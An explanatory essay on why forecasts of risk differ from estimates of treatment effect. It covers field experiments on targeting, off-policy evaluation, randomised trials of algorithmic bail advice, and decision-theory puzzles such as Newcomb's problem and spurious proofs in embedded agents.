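Suppose the hospital has only 100 doses of its treatment, and a third group of patients arrives, all terminally ill. 95% of them die without the treatment and 94% die with it.

| Group | Deaths untreated | Deaths treated | Lives saved per 100 doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 95% | 94% | 1 |
| Severe | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| Mild | 20% | 10% | 10 |

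An adviser that ranks patients by risk will send every dose to the terminal group and save one life. The same doses would save twenty patients in the severe group, or ten even in the mild group, which the adviser ranks last. The adviser's forecasts may be perfectly accurate, and better data or a larger model would only make it more certain that the terminal patients are most likely to die.

Ranking by risk would have worked before the terminal patients arrived, because severe patients had both the higher risk and the larger benefit. It works whenever the benefit rises with the risk, for instance if a drug removes a fixed fraction of everyone's risk. Other patterns are just as plausible. If an intervention multiplies everyone's odds of success by 1.5, a person's chance of success rises from 5% to 7%, from 50% to 60%, or from 95% to 97%, so people in the middle gain the most.

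Risk must also mean the risk *without* treatment. In the hospital's ordinary records, 54% of severe patients die, but 70% would die if none were treated. The recorded rate is lower because doctors treat most of these patients. If a treatment worked so well that doctors gave it to everyone who needed it, a model trained on the records could give low risk scores to the patients who need it most.

Organisations still use risk to decide whom to help, for understandable reasons. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) lists humanitarian aid, services for homeless people and early-warning systems in schools among the fields that rely on it. An agency can estimate risk from records it already has, including those from before the programme existed, but to estimate effects it needs data on people with and without the intervention.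 Many officials also believe that the worst-off gain the most from help, or that they should come first even if they don't.

### What field experiments show

In 2017 researchers sent text and email reminders to a random half of 25,167 students at three New York community colleges, urging them to renew their financial aid applications by a June deadline. The reminders raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43%. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) used the data to study which students a college should remind if it could remind only half. They estimated effects with a causal forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits people into groups so that the estimated effect of treatment differs as much as possible between groups. Reminding the half with the largest estimated effects would have achieved about 68% of the gain from reminding everyone (confidence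 interval 60% to 77%), compared with 50% for a random half.

Reminding the students least likely to file did very poorly, while reminding those most likely to file did well. Many students who would not otherwise file were probably too disengaged from college for a text message to matter; those who had dropped out by the time the messages went out, for example, responded less. The best rule gave top priority to students with a middling chance of filing, put those with a low chance last, and achieved about 75% of the gain. To build this rule, Athey and colleagues predicted each student's chance of filing without a reminder and assumed that reminders multiply everyone's odds of filing by the same factor. The causal forest makes no such assumption, but its estimates were noisier. A forecast can therefore be very useful for targeting by effect, provided that trial data determine how to use it.

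Mobile phone companies and subscription services face a similar choice when they try to reduce *churn*, the rate at which customers leave. They usually predicted who would leave and sent those customers an offer. Eva Ascarza's *Retention Futility* (2018) used two field experiments to compare this with targeting the customers most likely to respond. In one, a North American membership organisation added a gift to its renewal letter. In the other, a Middle Eastern phone company texted customers an offer of extra credit. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*, targeting by response cut churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points more than targeting by risk, and in some cases offers to the riskiest customers made more of them leave.

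An offer can drive customers away by reminding them that they have a choice. Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The perils of proactive churn prevention using plan recommendations*, report an experiment in which a company's recommendations of new plans increased churn. Their data support two explanations: the campaign weakened customers' habit of staying put, and it drew would-be leavers' attention to their past usage. But high-risk customers don't always respond badly. In *Target the Ego or Target the Group*, a telecoms company phoned a random subset of likely leavers, which lowered their churn by 1.9 percentage points from 17.2%. That result alone doesn't show whether calling other customers would have worked better.

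In poverty programmes there is a moral reason to favour the worst-off, so the size of the effect is not the only consideration. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) studied GiveDirectly, a charity Niehaus co-founded, which gave about $1,000 each to households with thatched roofs in randomly chosen villages in western Kenya. From 16 facts about each of 4,749 households, such as its size and assets, they predicted how much it would consume without the money and how much the money would change that. The half they predicted to be most deprived consumed 45% less per person than the half they predicted to benefit most, but the effect on consumption was 64% larger in the latter. Households headed by middle-aged adults tended to gain more, while those headed by the young or the old tended to be poorer.

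To weigh the two considerations, Haushofer and colleagues rank households by the gain in welfare

W(Y₀ + Δ) − W(Y₀)

where Y₀ is consumption without the transfer, Δ is the effect, and W is a curve that flattens as consumption rises, so that an extra dollar counts for more in a poor household. The formula needs both a forecast and an effect. Suppose W is the logarithm. Raising a household from 100 to 120 is then worth 0.18 and raising another from 200 to 230 is worth 0.14, so the poorer one comes first despite its smaller gain. If the richer household would instead reach 250, its gain is worth 0.22 and it comes first. With the Kenyan data and a conventional range of curves, the best allocation always included at least as many of the households with the largest effects as of the most deprived ones. In the published version of the study, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that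 targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive.

That result comes from one programme, and every household in the sample was already poor enough to have a thatched roof. There was some evidence that the more deprived households gained more on an index of food security. The statistical method also mattered. Ordinary regression picked groups that were somewhat poorer but benefited much less, because it greatly overestimated how much those groups would benefit.

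Sharma and Wilder compared targeting by risk with targeting by effect in five trials. The trials tested grants to very poor families in India, job training, acupuncture for headaches, licorice for sore throats after surgery, and small school classes. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but risk left much of the variation in benefit unexplained. To test how much good estimates of effect would help, they gave their model part of the outcomes in advance. Targeting by effect then did much better than targeting by risk. It usually still did better when they gave extra weight to the worst-off, and when they deliberately biased the data by deleting treated people who had done well and untreated people who had done badly.

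Agencies can't see outcomes in advance, and in most of the five trials the available information was not enough to estimate accurately who benefits. So these results don't justify replacing every risk score with an estimated effect. An agency with a small trial may be able to estimate risk precisely, but its decision depends on the effect, which it can estimate only noisily. It can test a rule based on each estimate on held-out trial data, as Athey and colleagues did, and use the better one.

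Running more experiments may improve targeting more than collecting more background variables. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) use repeated marketing experiments to estimate how responsive each customer is. About 80% of the gains from their targeting came from this underlying responsiveness, and the rest came from observable characteristics. Companies can run many experiments on the same customers, but a hospital usually can't do this with a treatment for a fatal disease.

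### Estimating what an adviser's policy would achieve

An adviser that makes a recommendation for every patient is in effect proposing a *policy*. The most direct way to evaluate it is a trial that randomly assigns patients to treatment under the adviser's policy or under the usual practice. But a new trial for every version of an adviser would be slow, and some versions may be dangerous. Researchers can often use data from decisions that people or software have already made instead. Computer scientists call this *off-policy evaluation*, because the data come from a different policy than the one under study.

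The simplest method is to look only at cases in which the logged action happens to match the recommendation, and to weight each by the inverse of the probability of that action. If the doctors treat one mild patient in five, each treated mild patient stands in for five. With d(Z) for the action that the adviser recommends to a patient with records Z, the estimated death rate under its policy is

V(d) = average over all patients of 1[X = d(Z)] · Y / P(X | Z)

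The bracket is 1 if the logged action X matches the recommendation and 0 if it doesn't. Here is the calculation for the original 1,000 patients.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Probability of the logged action | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 320 | 160 | 80% | 1.25 | 400 | 200 |
| Mild, treated | 120 | 12 | 20% | 5 | 600 | 60 |
| Severe, untreated | 80 | 56 | 20% | 5 | 400 | 280 |
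| Mild, untreated | 480 | 96 | 80% | 1.25 | 600 | 120 |

The treated rows now represent a full population of 1,000, with 200 + 60 = 260 deaths, or 26%. The untreated rows represent the same population, with 280 + 120 = 400 deaths, or 40%. The adjustment formula gave the same death rates earlier for treating everyone and for treating no one.

The same table can be used to evaluate any other rule based on severity. Suppose one adviser recommends treating everyone and a second recommends treating only severe cases. The doctors' decisions match the first adviser's in 440 cases and the second's in 800. Among the matching cases, 39% of patients died for the first adviser and 32% for the second, so the second looks better on both measures. But after weighting, the death rate is 26% under the first adviser's policy and 32% (200 + 120 deaths) under the second's, barely below the current 32.4%. A hospital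 that chose its adviser by agreement with expert doctors, or by the raw outcomes of matching cases, would have 60 more deaths per thousand patients than if it had chosen the first adviser.

The method makes three main assumptions. The probabilities must be known, or at least estimated well. Every action the adviser recommends must have had some chance of being chosen, because otherwise the log has no case to represent it. There must also be no hidden confounder. Doctors' decisions can easily violate this last assumption, since a doctor may act on a patient's grey complexion without recording it. Software that chooses partly at random is in a better position, because it can record the probability of each choice and nothing outside the record influences the draw.

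*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, by Léon Bottou and colleagues (2013), describes a classic application to a running computer system, the placement of advertisements on Microsoft's search engine Bing. They randomly varied a threshold that controls how many advertisements appear above the search results, then reweighted the logs to estimate what would have happened with other settings. This let engineers compare many settings with data from one experiment. The idea behind this reweighting goes back to a 1952 paper on survey sampling by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson.

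The estimates become unreliable when the logged action was rare. For a group of n patients with death rate m under an action that the doctors chose with probability p, the variance of the weighted estimate is

(m/p − m²) / n

For a policy of leaving all 400 severe patients untreated, m is 0.7 and p is 0.2, which gives a standard error of 8.7 percentage points. If the doctors had left only 1% of severe patients untreated, the estimate would depend on about four people, each weighted by 100, and the standard error would be 42 points. The hospital would need about 23 times as many patients to match the earlier precision. The problem is worse for an agent that takes many steps, because the probabilities multiply. If a logged system chose each of ten steps by tossing a coin, only about one run in a thousand would match any particular ten-step plan.

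A common improvement starts from a model's prediction for every patient and uses the weights only to correct its errors. Sharma and Wilder use this *doubly robust* estimator, in which patient i contributes

m̂(Zᵢ, x) + 1[Xᵢ = x] · (Yᵢ − m̂(Zᵢ, x)) / P(x | Zᵢ)

Here m̂ is the predicted outcome under action x. The name means that the estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. For the untreated severe patients, a model that correctly predicts a 70% death rate would lower the standard error from 8.7 points to 5.1. It cannot remove the problem, because the answer depends mostly on the model when an action is very rare.

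Another mistake is to use the same data to find a policy and to evaluate it, because among many candidate policies some will look good by luck. Athey and colleagues avoided this by dividing the students into ten groups and choosing whom to remind in each group with a model trained on the other nine.

### Trials that show or withhold advice

Off-policy evaluation estimates what would happen if everyone did what the adviser recommends. In courts and hospitals a person usually makes the final decision and can ignore the advice, so we also need to know what changes when that person sees it.

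Researchers began such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in 2017. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula based on age and criminal history, rates the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the score in every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) covers the first 1,891 cases. The judge chose a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the score and in 705 of 948 with it. In the first group, 29% of people later missed court, compared with 30% in the second.

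The score affected which defendants had to pay cash bail, but had little effect on how many did. In a comparison of decisions and recommendations by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), the judge went against the recommendation in 30% of cases without seeing it and in about 24% after seeing it. Where the formula recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the score and 52% with it. Where the formula recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without the score and 11% with it. These two shifts nearly cancel in the totals.

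Whether those changes were improvements is hard to measure. A judge can err by releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime, or by requiring bail from someone who would not have. No record reveals errors of the second kind, because nobody sees what a person held to bail would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that a randomised trial gets around it. The hidden errors can be written as a difference:

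P(bail, would not offend) = P(would not offend if released) − P(released, did not offend)

The first quantity on the right is unknown, but the lottery makes it the same with and without the score, so it cancels out of the comparison between the two groups. The change in the error rate is therefore the change in the share of people who were released and offended, minus the change in the share who were released and did not offend, and both shares are on record.

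In Imai and colleagues' figures, the share of defendants who were released and committed a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3% when the judge saw the score, and the share who were released and committed no new crime rose from 52.4% to 53.1%. The error rate therefore fell by about 1.7 points. The same calculation for missing court gives a rise of 0.8 points. Both estimates have a standard error of nearly 4 points, so neither is distinguishable from zero. This agrees with Ben-Michael and colleagues' finding that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. With standard errors this large, the trial could also have missed an improvement or a deterioration of several points.

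This design requires that the person arrested not know whether the judge saw the score, since that knowledge might change their behaviour. The judge must also decide each case without being influenced by scores from earlier ones. If seeing hundreds of scores teaches a judge to imitate the formula, the judge's decisions without a score will change too, and the trial will understate the score's effect. Randomising by judge or by court would avoid this problem but leave far fewer units to compare.

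Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimate what would have happened if the formula had decided alone. The trial had no such cases, so they can only calculate upper and lower bounds, but these are tight enough to show that the formula would have done worse than the judge, in particular by requiring cash bail from more people who didn't need it. A large language model also did worse than the judge, though it was a model from 2024 or earlier.

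This seems to conflict with *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated that algorithmic bail decisions could reduce every category of crime while also lowering the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. They found that judges treat noise as signal. Both results can be true, because they concern different algorithms in different courts, and because an estimate of what an algorithm could achieve if it made the decisions does not tell us what a judge will do with its advice. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculate very large social returns for algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. They conclude that governments should spend more on developing and carefully evaluating algorithms, but not necessarily expand the ones studied.

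### Why accurate advice may change nothing, or do harm

Advice affects a decision only when the person would otherwise have decided differently. Suppose a doctor makes the right call for 90 of 100 patients, and so does an adviser. If both are wrong about the same ten patients, the advice changes nothing. If they are wrong about different patients, they disagree about 20, and each is right about ten of those. A doctor who always defers to the adviser still gets 90 right. One who defers only when the adviser is right gets 100, and one who defers only when it is wrong gets 80. The adviser is equally accurate in every case, but the value of its advice depends on whether the doctor can tell when to listen, which a test of the adviser alone cannot measure.

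Advice can also rest on accurate forecasts of the wrong quantity. If the hospital's doctors had been giving their 100 doses to severe patients, and a new risk score led them to switch to terminal patients, 19 more people would die even if every forecast were correct. Reporting the estimated effect of treatment along with the risk would prevent this error. A bail decision is closer to the umbrella example, because it depends mainly on what the person would do if released, which can be forecast. But bail itself also affects people who cannot pay it, and the payoff should include those effects.

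A correct forecast can lead to a bad recommendation if the adviser's threshold implies the wrong trade-off. Requiring bail makes sense if

p · (cost of a crime) > (1 − p) · (cost of unnecessary bail)

where p is the chance that the person would commit a crime if released. A formula that recommends bail whenever p exceeds 30% assumes that unnecessary bail costs less than 43% as much as a crime. A judge who thinks it costs more is right to overrule the formula in some cases, even if every probability is correct. Imai and colleagues conclude that the recommendations in Dane County may be too severe unless the county puts a high enough cost on new crimes and missed hearings.

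The same trial also provided suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. The score had no substantial effect on racial differences.

People may also need practice before they can use an adviser well. Earlier experiments often found that people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that the design of these studies may be partly responsible. When people learn the right answer after each case, they get better at judging their own accuracy, the accuracy of the advice and how to combine the two. If that is correct, a short trial without feedback will underrate an adviser that people would learn to use over time. But in a bail court some of this feedback is never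 available, because a judge who requires cash bail doesn't find out what the person would have done on a signature bond.

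## Whether a deliberating agent should treat its own choice as evidence

Anyone who knows the hospital's habits can forecast that a severely ill patient has an 80% chance of being treated. A nurse who sees a doctor order the treatment can also infer that the patient is probably severely ill. The doctor learns nothing about severity from her own order, because she had already examined the patient. But agents don't always know what influences their choices. When an agent doesn't know, should it treat each choice it is considering as evidence about that choice's hidden causes, or consider only what the choice would bring about?

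*Evidential decision theory*, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), rates an act a by what the agent should expect on learning that it will do a:

Σ_y P(y | a) · u(a, y)

Here y ranges over the possible states of the world and u is the value of doing a in state y. *Causal decision theory* rates the act by what doing it would bring about. In Pearl's notation:

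Σ_y P(y | do(a)) · u(a, y)

The *smoking lesion* is a standard test case. In Big Tobacco's Dream, Stern's version from *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, smoking is harmless, and its correlation with lung cancer is due entirely to a gene that causes both. Suppose half the population carries the gene, and 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers smoke. Cancer develops in 60% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers, whether or not they smoke. Smoking adds 10 points of pleasure, and cancer subtracts 100 points.

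Four in five smokers carry the gene, so 50% of smokers get cancer, against 20% of non-smokers. The evidential value of smoking is 10 − 50 = −40 and that of abstaining is −20, so an evidential agent abstains. But if everybody smoked, or nobody did, 35% would get cancer. The causal values are therefore −25 for smoking and −35 for abstaining, so a causal agent smokes. Abstaining would be evidence that the agent lacks the gene, but it would not change whether the agent has it. The evidential agent seems to repeat the error of the hospital administrator who read a conditional forecast as an effect, and models trained on records of other agents' actions can make a similar error about their own actions.

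Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, seems to favor treating your choice as evidence. You are offered a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor has already forecast your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
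|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. The evidential value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the evidential value of taking both is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The causal calculation treats the contents of the boxes as already fixed. If p is your probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

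Under evidential decision theory, taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. A friend who knows you well might be that accurate.

In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave much richer than people who take both. A causal decision theorist accepts this but replies that the predictor rewards a type of person, and that each of those rich people would have had another $1,000 if they had taken both boxes. The comparison and the reply are both true, so further facts about the boxes won't settle the dispute.

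### The tickle defence

Some evidential decision theorists deny that their theory gives the wrong answer about smoking. The gene presumably leads people to smoke only by producing a craving, which they can feel (the "tickle") before deciding. Among people with equally strong cravings, those who smoke carry the gene no more often than those who abstain. Once a person takes their craving into account, smoking is no longer evidence of cancer, and the evidential calculation also recommends smoking. Ellery Eells and Huw Price developed versions of this defence in the 1980s.

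The defence applies Pearl's rule that, once the direct causes of an act are known, it makes no difference whether the act came about naturally or through an intervention. The same rule explains why the doctor learns nothing from her own order. The defence probably does make the two theories agree in most everyday cases that resemble the smoking lesion.

This defence doesn't work in general, though. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, describes a Newcomb predictor that takes into account both the subject's inclination and whether the subject will follow through on it. A subject inclined to take one box then still gains evidence from the final choice. The defence also requires agents to know their own inclinations, and a person can misread a faint craving.

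### Is choosing an intervention?

Glymour and Meek make a more ambitious attempt to reconcile the theories in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994). They argue from four premises that the two camps can share the evidential rule and disagree only about what kind of event a decision is.

1. An agent should choose the option that has the highest expected value conditional on choosing it.
2. The option is a decision, and a decision is an intervention. It sets the act, and none of the other factors in the causal graph influences it.
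3. Two things are statistically independent unless one causes the other, they have a common cause, or someone has conditioned on a common effect of both. This is the *causal Markov condition*.
4. The gene and the prediction are not effects of the act.

On this account, a decision to smoke is therefore not evidence of the gene, and a decision to take both boxes is not evidence that a box is empty, so an agent that follows the evidential rule will smoke and take both boxes. In *Decision and Intervention*, Stern quotes the account's proponents as saying that the theories differ over "the causal processes at work in the context of decision making". Pearl takes a similar view. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) cite a passage in which he holds that actions by definition make the usual statistics irrelevant, because they change the probabilities that acts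 normally obey.

The second premise is the weakest. In a randomised trial, a lottery stops severity from influencing who gets treated, but deliberation does not. The hospital's doctors deliberate about every patient, and their deliberation is why treatment goes mostly to severe patients. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who regards its choice as an intervention must believe that the predictor can't foresee it, despite the predictor's record.

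Defenders can answer that only interventions are genuine choices, and that rules of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. As Stern explains this reply, you should be confident that you are not intervening, but decide as if you were. An agent that follows this advice bases its decision on an assumption it thinks is almost certainly false.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz adds two objections in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*. First, suppose earlier events fully determine the agent's choice, and the predictor errs only because it sees those events imperfectly. Then no intervention on the choice is possible in the technical sense, but a robot could be in this position and would still have to decide. Second, a random electrical fluctuation that made the agent's arm reach for one box would be an intervention in the technical sense, though it has nothing to do with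 what the agent wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* likewise describes an intervention as a suitably independent causal process with no essential connection to human action.

The third premise fails when the agent is unsure of the probabilities. In an example of Stern's, two meteorologists forecast rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai. One puts the chance of each at 80% and the other at 40%, and you think they are equally likely to be right, so your probability of bad air is 60%. If you then see rain in New Orleans, the first meteorologist becomes twice as likely to be right as the second, and your probability of bad air should rise to about 67%. The rain is evidence of bad air for you even though the two are causally independent. A decision can be evidence in the same way. Schwarz imagines an agent who considers two hypotheses equally likely.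 Under one, a certain decision and cancer are both 90% likely, and under the other, both are 10% likely. The decision and cancer are independent within each hypothesis, yet conditional on the decision, the agent's probability of cancer rises from 50% to 82%. A rule that conditions on interventions would therefore advise against the decision because of a spurious correlation.

Evidence about the future causes another problem. *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock, 2015) extends the interventionist approach to crystal balls and time travellers, and Stern discusses a case where the extension gives a non-causal answer. A burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door if necessary. Your crystal ball shows your own door lying flat tomorrow morning. If you kick it down yourself tonight, the chance that he has picked your house is one in 1,000, but if you don't,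 he is probably the one who will break it. Conditional on what you saw, the intervention of kicking the door is therefore strong evidence that he hasn't picked your house, although it has no influence on him. Stern proposes treating the vision as if some cause unrelated to you or the burglar were going to bring the door down.

A simpler repair, which goes back to David Lewis and Brian Skyrms in the early 1980s, abandons the first premise. List the hypotheses K about how outcomes depend on the agent's acts, evaluate the act under each, and average:

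Σ_K P(K) · Σ_y P(y | a, K) · u(a, y)

The formula weights each hypothesis K by P(K), the agent's present confidence in it, which the agent does not revise in light of the act it is considering. In Newcomb's problem the hypotheses are "the million is there" and "the box is empty", and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more under each. Schwarz points out that this formula doesn't require the choice to be an intervention. The agent may believe that its genes and upbringing fully determine its choice and still calculate what each option would cause.

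This seems the right approach for planning. But it replaces the evidential rule rather than reinterpreting it, so the two camps disagree about what makes a choice rational, not just about causal processes.

### Can a deliberating agent forecast its own choice?

None of these formulas contains P(a), the agent's own probability that it will do a. Some philosophers think a deliberating agent should have no such probability. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) separates a weak thesis, that an agent can't be certain which option it will choose, from a strong one, that it assigns its options no probabilities at all. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend the strong thesis.

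On a common view, your probability for an event is the price at which you would buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the event happens. Suppose you are choosing between tea and coffee, and tea is worth $4 more to you. If someone offers you a bet on your choosing coffee that costs $10 and pays $15, you should take it and drink coffee, because the $5 profit outweighs your preference. If the bet costs $4 and pays $6, the odds are the same, but you should refuse because the profit is only $2. Spohn concludes that whether you accept depends on the size of the gain, so you can't infer from the odds how likely you think you are to choose coffee.

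Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers a bet that pays $10 if you choose tea, which you prefer to coffee. You can buy the bet at any price up to $10, choose tea and lose nothing. If the highest price you would pay measures your probability of choosing tea, you are certain to choose it. But if you are certain you won't choose coffee, coffee isn't an option for you. Only the rational options would be left, so a theory of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this result by denying that you should assign probabilities to your options.

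Rabinowicz replies that you would not pay $10 if you had any doubt about choosing tea afterwards. He notes that a motorist may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if there is some doubt about the swerve. Levi answers that you choose the bet and the drink as a package, which leaves no room for doubt. Levi may be right, but then the price measures your control over the drink, and it is no longer clear why it should also measure a belief. Rabinowicz concludes that we should stop identifying probabilities with betting prices, because the offer of a bet can change the probability it is supposed to measure. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, find the same problem in other cases.

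Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that would avoid the interference, though he admits that such conditions are rare. You agree to a price before learning whether you will have to buy the bet or sell it. Because you don't know which it will be, the bet gives you no motive to choose either drink, and the price you accept equals your probability.

By 2007 Levi was claiming only that the probabilities an agent assigns to its own choices are useless for deliberation, not that they are incoherent. Rabinowicz suggests two uses for them. An agent can save time by not thinking hard about unattractive options it is unlikely to choose. The probabilities also explain why some decisions are unstable. In Death in Damascus, a man must choose between Aleppo and Damascus, and Death will be waiting in whichever city Death has predicted he will choose. As he leans towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident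 that Death is there, so Damascus looks safer. As he then leans towards Damascus, Aleppo looks safer again.

The philosopher James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, goes further and argues that agents need beliefs about their own decisions to understand themselves as the causes of what they do. These beliefs are unusual because they are self-fulfilling. If I become confident that I will decide to go, that confidence helps cause the decision. Joyce agrees with his opponents that "I will probably do it, so I should" is always bad reasoning, and that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects arguments from agency, betting and decision theory against assigning probabilities to one's own choices while deliberating, and proposes further uses for these probabilities.

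Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words. They imagine a phone assistant that forecasts its owner's choices from past purchases and dinner reservations. While he is still reading the menu, it could put the chance that he orders fish at 70%. That forecast is meaningful, but the two sides dispute whether the owner's own half-formed intention should also count as a belief. Both sides agree that the 70% gives him no reason to order the fish, which is the point that matters for planning.

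The restriction applies only to the present choice. Levi allows agents to forecast their own later choices, and planning often depends on such forecasts. For example, a smoker who expects to give in to temptation tomorrow has a good reason not to buy cigarettes today.

Levi also uses the thesis to dismiss Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent believes that the predictor foresees 99% of choices of each kind, and also that 99% of predictions of each kind come true. Together these figures imply a 50% probability that the agent will take one box. If the agent may not assign a probability to its own choice, the problem is ill-posed. But the evidential calculation needs only the probability of each prediction given each choice, and Rabinowicz points out that an agent can have such conditional probabilities without any probability for the choice itself. The thesis therefore does not resolve the dispute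 over whether to take one box or both.

### An agent that can prove what it will do

A computer program might be able to work out its own choice with certainty. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the *five-and-ten problem* to show why this is a problem. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. If it already knows that it will take the $5, it assigns zero probability to taking the $10, so its forecast conditional on taking the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined.

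An agent that uses logic instead of probability can go wrong in a stranger way. Suppose it knows its own program and the program that pays it. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x is larger than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5, even though this rule looks sensible. Let S be the sentence "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0".

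1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5.
2. S is then true. Its first half is true because the agent takes $5 and gets $5. Its second half is true because in standard logic "if p, then q" counts as true whenever p is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent knows both programs, so it can prove this too.
4. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 states that if a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S.
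5. So S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that if it took the $10, it would get nothing. That conditional is true only because the agent takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. More thinking won't help, because the agent has made no logical mistake, and it never takes the $10 to see what happens.

The outcome in this example depends on the agent's design. An agent that looks for the shortest proof about both bills, and then takes the better bill, will get the $10 because the genuine proof is very short. But if the payment program is more complicated, the genuine proof gets longer, while a spurious one may not.

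Making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do doesn't help much either. An agent that always turns left might reason that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case many other things would go wrong too. It then avoids turning right, even though turning right wouldn't cause those problems. Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, gives it data about what follows each one. Even then, the results of an unpredictable action may differ from those of a habit. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an interviewer who can read a job applicant's source code won't hire a program that routinely steals, though a single random theft might go unpunished.

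Cutting an arrow in a causal graph solves the original problem. If we replace the agent's program with "take $10" and leave the payment program unchanged, the payment is $10. A commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* therefore attributes the whole difficulty to using a logical "if" instead of a counterfactual one. A commenter on another post, *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, accepts that post's solution but notes that it is basically Pearl's do-operator and so might fail on other problems that researchers hoped the logical approach would solve.

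Suppose two computers in separate rooms run the same deterministic program on the same input. Each can either keep $1,000 or have $1,000,000 sent to the other. Neither output causes the other. If we set one output by intervention and leave the other alone, keeping the $1,000 is better whatever the other computer does. If the program chooses this way, each computer ends up with $1,000 when it could have had $1,000,000. Yet the two outputs can't differ, because the same program can't give two answers to the same input.

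We could add a node to the graph for "what this program outputs" and intervene on that, so that both computers change together. But the node stands for a mathematical fact. To set it to a different value, we have to say what else would be different if a calculation had a different answer, including whether the output of a slightly different program that always gives the same answer would also change. A causal graph describes what happens when someone alters a mechanism, and nobody can alter what a given program computes.

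Researchers call suppositions of this kind *logical counterfactuals*, and there is no accepted theory of them. Garrabrant conjectured that proof lengths could help separate real consequences of a false supposition from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent whose payoff for one action depends on whether arithmetic is consistent. In that case, the proof-length test counts an intuitively spurious consequence as real.

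### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Another approach changes what the agent chooses. *Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has the agent select a policy by its value before any observations, and then follow it:

choose the policy π with the highest Σ_w P(w) · u(w, π)

Here w ranges over possible worlds, P is the agent's probability before it has observed anything, and u(w, π) is the value of following π in world w. In Newcomb's problem, an agent with a policy of taking one box will usually find the million in it, so the theory recommends taking one box. It also recommends that the two computers send each other the money.

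Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the theory with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob knows how Alice reasons, and he does best by stating his true belief. If Alice draws a low card and shows it, p is zero and she loses nothing. If she hides the low card and Bob expects her to hide every card, p is one half and she loses 25 cents.

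An updateless Alice keeps her low card hidden, even though showing it looks obviously better. If she is the kind of player who shows low cards, Bob will take a hidden card to be high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card. Her average loss is then 50 cents a game, compared with 25 cents if she never shows a card.

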